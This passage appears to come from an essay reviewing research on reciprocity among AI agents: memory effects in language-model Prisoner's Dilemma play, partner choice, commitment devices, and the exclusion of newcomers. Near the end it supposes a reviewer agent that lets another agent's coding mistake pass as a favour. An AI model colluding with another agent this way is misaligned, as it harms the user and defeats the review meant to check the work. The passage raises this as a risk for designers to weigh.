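A better sign of reciprocity would be that an agent treats good and bad partners differently. *SODE* (2026) proposes to measure this by subtracting an agent's rate of cooperation with exploitative partners from its rate with generous ones. An agent that always cooperates or always defects scores zero. A second measure is how much an agent's cooperation falls after a betrayal, though a large fall is not necessarily good. *The Memory Curse* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Akata and colleagues in which language models could cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's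 Dilemma but often became unforgiving after a defection. In a help exchange, such agents would behave much like the Grim Trigger pairs that Back and Flache analysed, which broke up the first time both partners were in distress.

Memory can reduce cooperation even when agents are free to move away. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash moved around a plane and played the Prisoner's Dilemma with whoever was nearby. The researchers gave them personality scores and memories of different lengths. Even a minimal memory greatly reduced cooperation. As memory grew longer, stable groups of cooperators gave way to groups that repeatedly formed and collapsed, and finally to scattered defection. The agents' written reasoning about the past also became more negative with longer memory.

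This counts against the idea that agents help a partner in return because they remember it. But when the agents had no assigned personalities, cooperation largely survived. So the effect of memory depended on how the researchers had described the agents to the model, and a different description might produce agents that remember favours more readily than grievances. The option to leave was also rather crude, since an agent that moves away from one bad neighbour may lose several good ones.

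*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) uses a more precise option. Eight agents form a network, and after each round of actions a random draw gives an agent the chance to drop a particular neighbour or connect with a particular stranger. All eight run on the same model, or four models run two agents each. Researchers could adapt such a network to let language models choose between an unlucky old partner and a reliable new one, the choice that would best test attachment in people. The Prisoner's Dilemma experiments above have no unlucky partners, because a player can always cooperate if it chooses to.

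Designers can also combine a language model with an explicit rule. *Reciprocity as the Foundational Substrate of Society* (2025) proposes agents that keep a separate history for each partner, estimate how likely that partner is to return help, and cut back if the balance remains unfavourable. This is strict reciprocity that tolerates a temporary imbalance. It remains a proposal, but an explicit rule would make the condition for helping easier to inspect than a tendency within the model. A prompt alone is a fragile basis for the disposition, because an instruction to help had a large effect on the busy agents in *The Helpful Agent Problem* and the next user can delete such an instruction.

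### What designers gain

An alternative to giving agents a disposition to cooperate is to bind them. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) count commitments among the capabilities agents need for cooperation, by which they mean ways to overcome an incentive to go back on an arrangement. In one of their examples, a self-driving car needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another car may make room, but only if the first commits to moving on and not staying in its lane. Their survey covers reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware as commitment devices, and distinguishes unconditional from conditional commitments.

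An unconditional device would make A help B whatever B did, while a conditional one would make A help if B did its part, which is the kind of offer Schulz-Schaeffer describes. If A is only disposed to help, nothing forces it to do so. Designers who want more certainty can add agreements with penalties, as in the models of Han and colleagues.

A disposition has the advantage that it can cover situations no agreement mentions, as in the example of the backup programs and the flood. Frasheri and colleagues were thinking of applications such as search and rescue and farming, where machines may be far from their operator and have unreliable communications. These machines can't always ask a person what to do, and may have no time to negotiate.

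Steady partners also meet often enough for their current behaviour to affect later interactions, which helped the learners on sparse networks. They also spend less effort looking for help. In the Mälardalen simulations, agents sent 40% of their requests to a randomly chosen agent, even after they had learned who was helpful. In a population of ten that is half unhelpful, five of a helpful agent's nine possible partners are unhelpful, so it sends them about 22% of its requests by chance (0.4 × 5/9). Frasheri and colleagues found that helpful agents did worse in such mixed populations than in mostly helpful ones, and suggested that helpful agents should choose each other as partners.

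### What others may lose

That suggestion would make it harder for newcomers to find cooperative partners. Suppose 80 of 100 agents are cooperative, and 60 of these have settled into pairs that no longer look for partners. The remaining 40 include all 20 defectors, so a newcomer will meet a defector half the time instead of one time in five. The agents it meets may also be unable to tell it from a defector. The Mälardalen agents avoid this by asking every agent they have no experience with before they settle on favourites. Designers could also check for exclusion by measuring cooperation with new partners separately from cooperation in general, as *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) does.

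Exploitation is a danger mainly for agents whose help is easy to predict. In the work of Anastassacos and colleagues, agents learned to find and cheat cooperators before they learned to cooperate. Son and colleagues found that longer histories made such cheating easier for a while, because defectors could use them to distinguish agents that always cooperate from agents that retaliate. A model that cooperates in every round would be an obvious target. A designer therefore has to decide how many refusals an agent should tolerate, and the best number depends on how often honest partners are unable to help.

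Loyalty between two agents can also harm people outside the relationship. If one agent writes software and another reviews it, and each has often helped the other, the reviewer might let a mistake pass as a favour, to the user's detriment. Dafoe and colleagues include exclusion and collusion among the potential downsides of cooperative AI, and warn that some cooperative abilities are closely related to coercive ones. The Prisoner's Dilemma experiments don't show how serious this harm is, because only the players receive payoffs. The early Mälardalen model did include a conflict of this kind, because an agent that accepted a request abandoned its current task for good. When every task depended on another, agents dropped the most tasks and completed only about 30% of those they attempted, roughly what they could have managed alone.

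A designer could forbid favours that affect a third party's interests and let agents share only spare computing time or information. Rotating the reviewers would be simpler, but it would give up the benefits of a steady partnership. That loss could be large for people, who cooperated much less in an experiment when their partners were shuffled. Most of the language models in the same experiment cooperated with shuffled partners about as much as with fixed ones, or more, so they might lose little from rotation.
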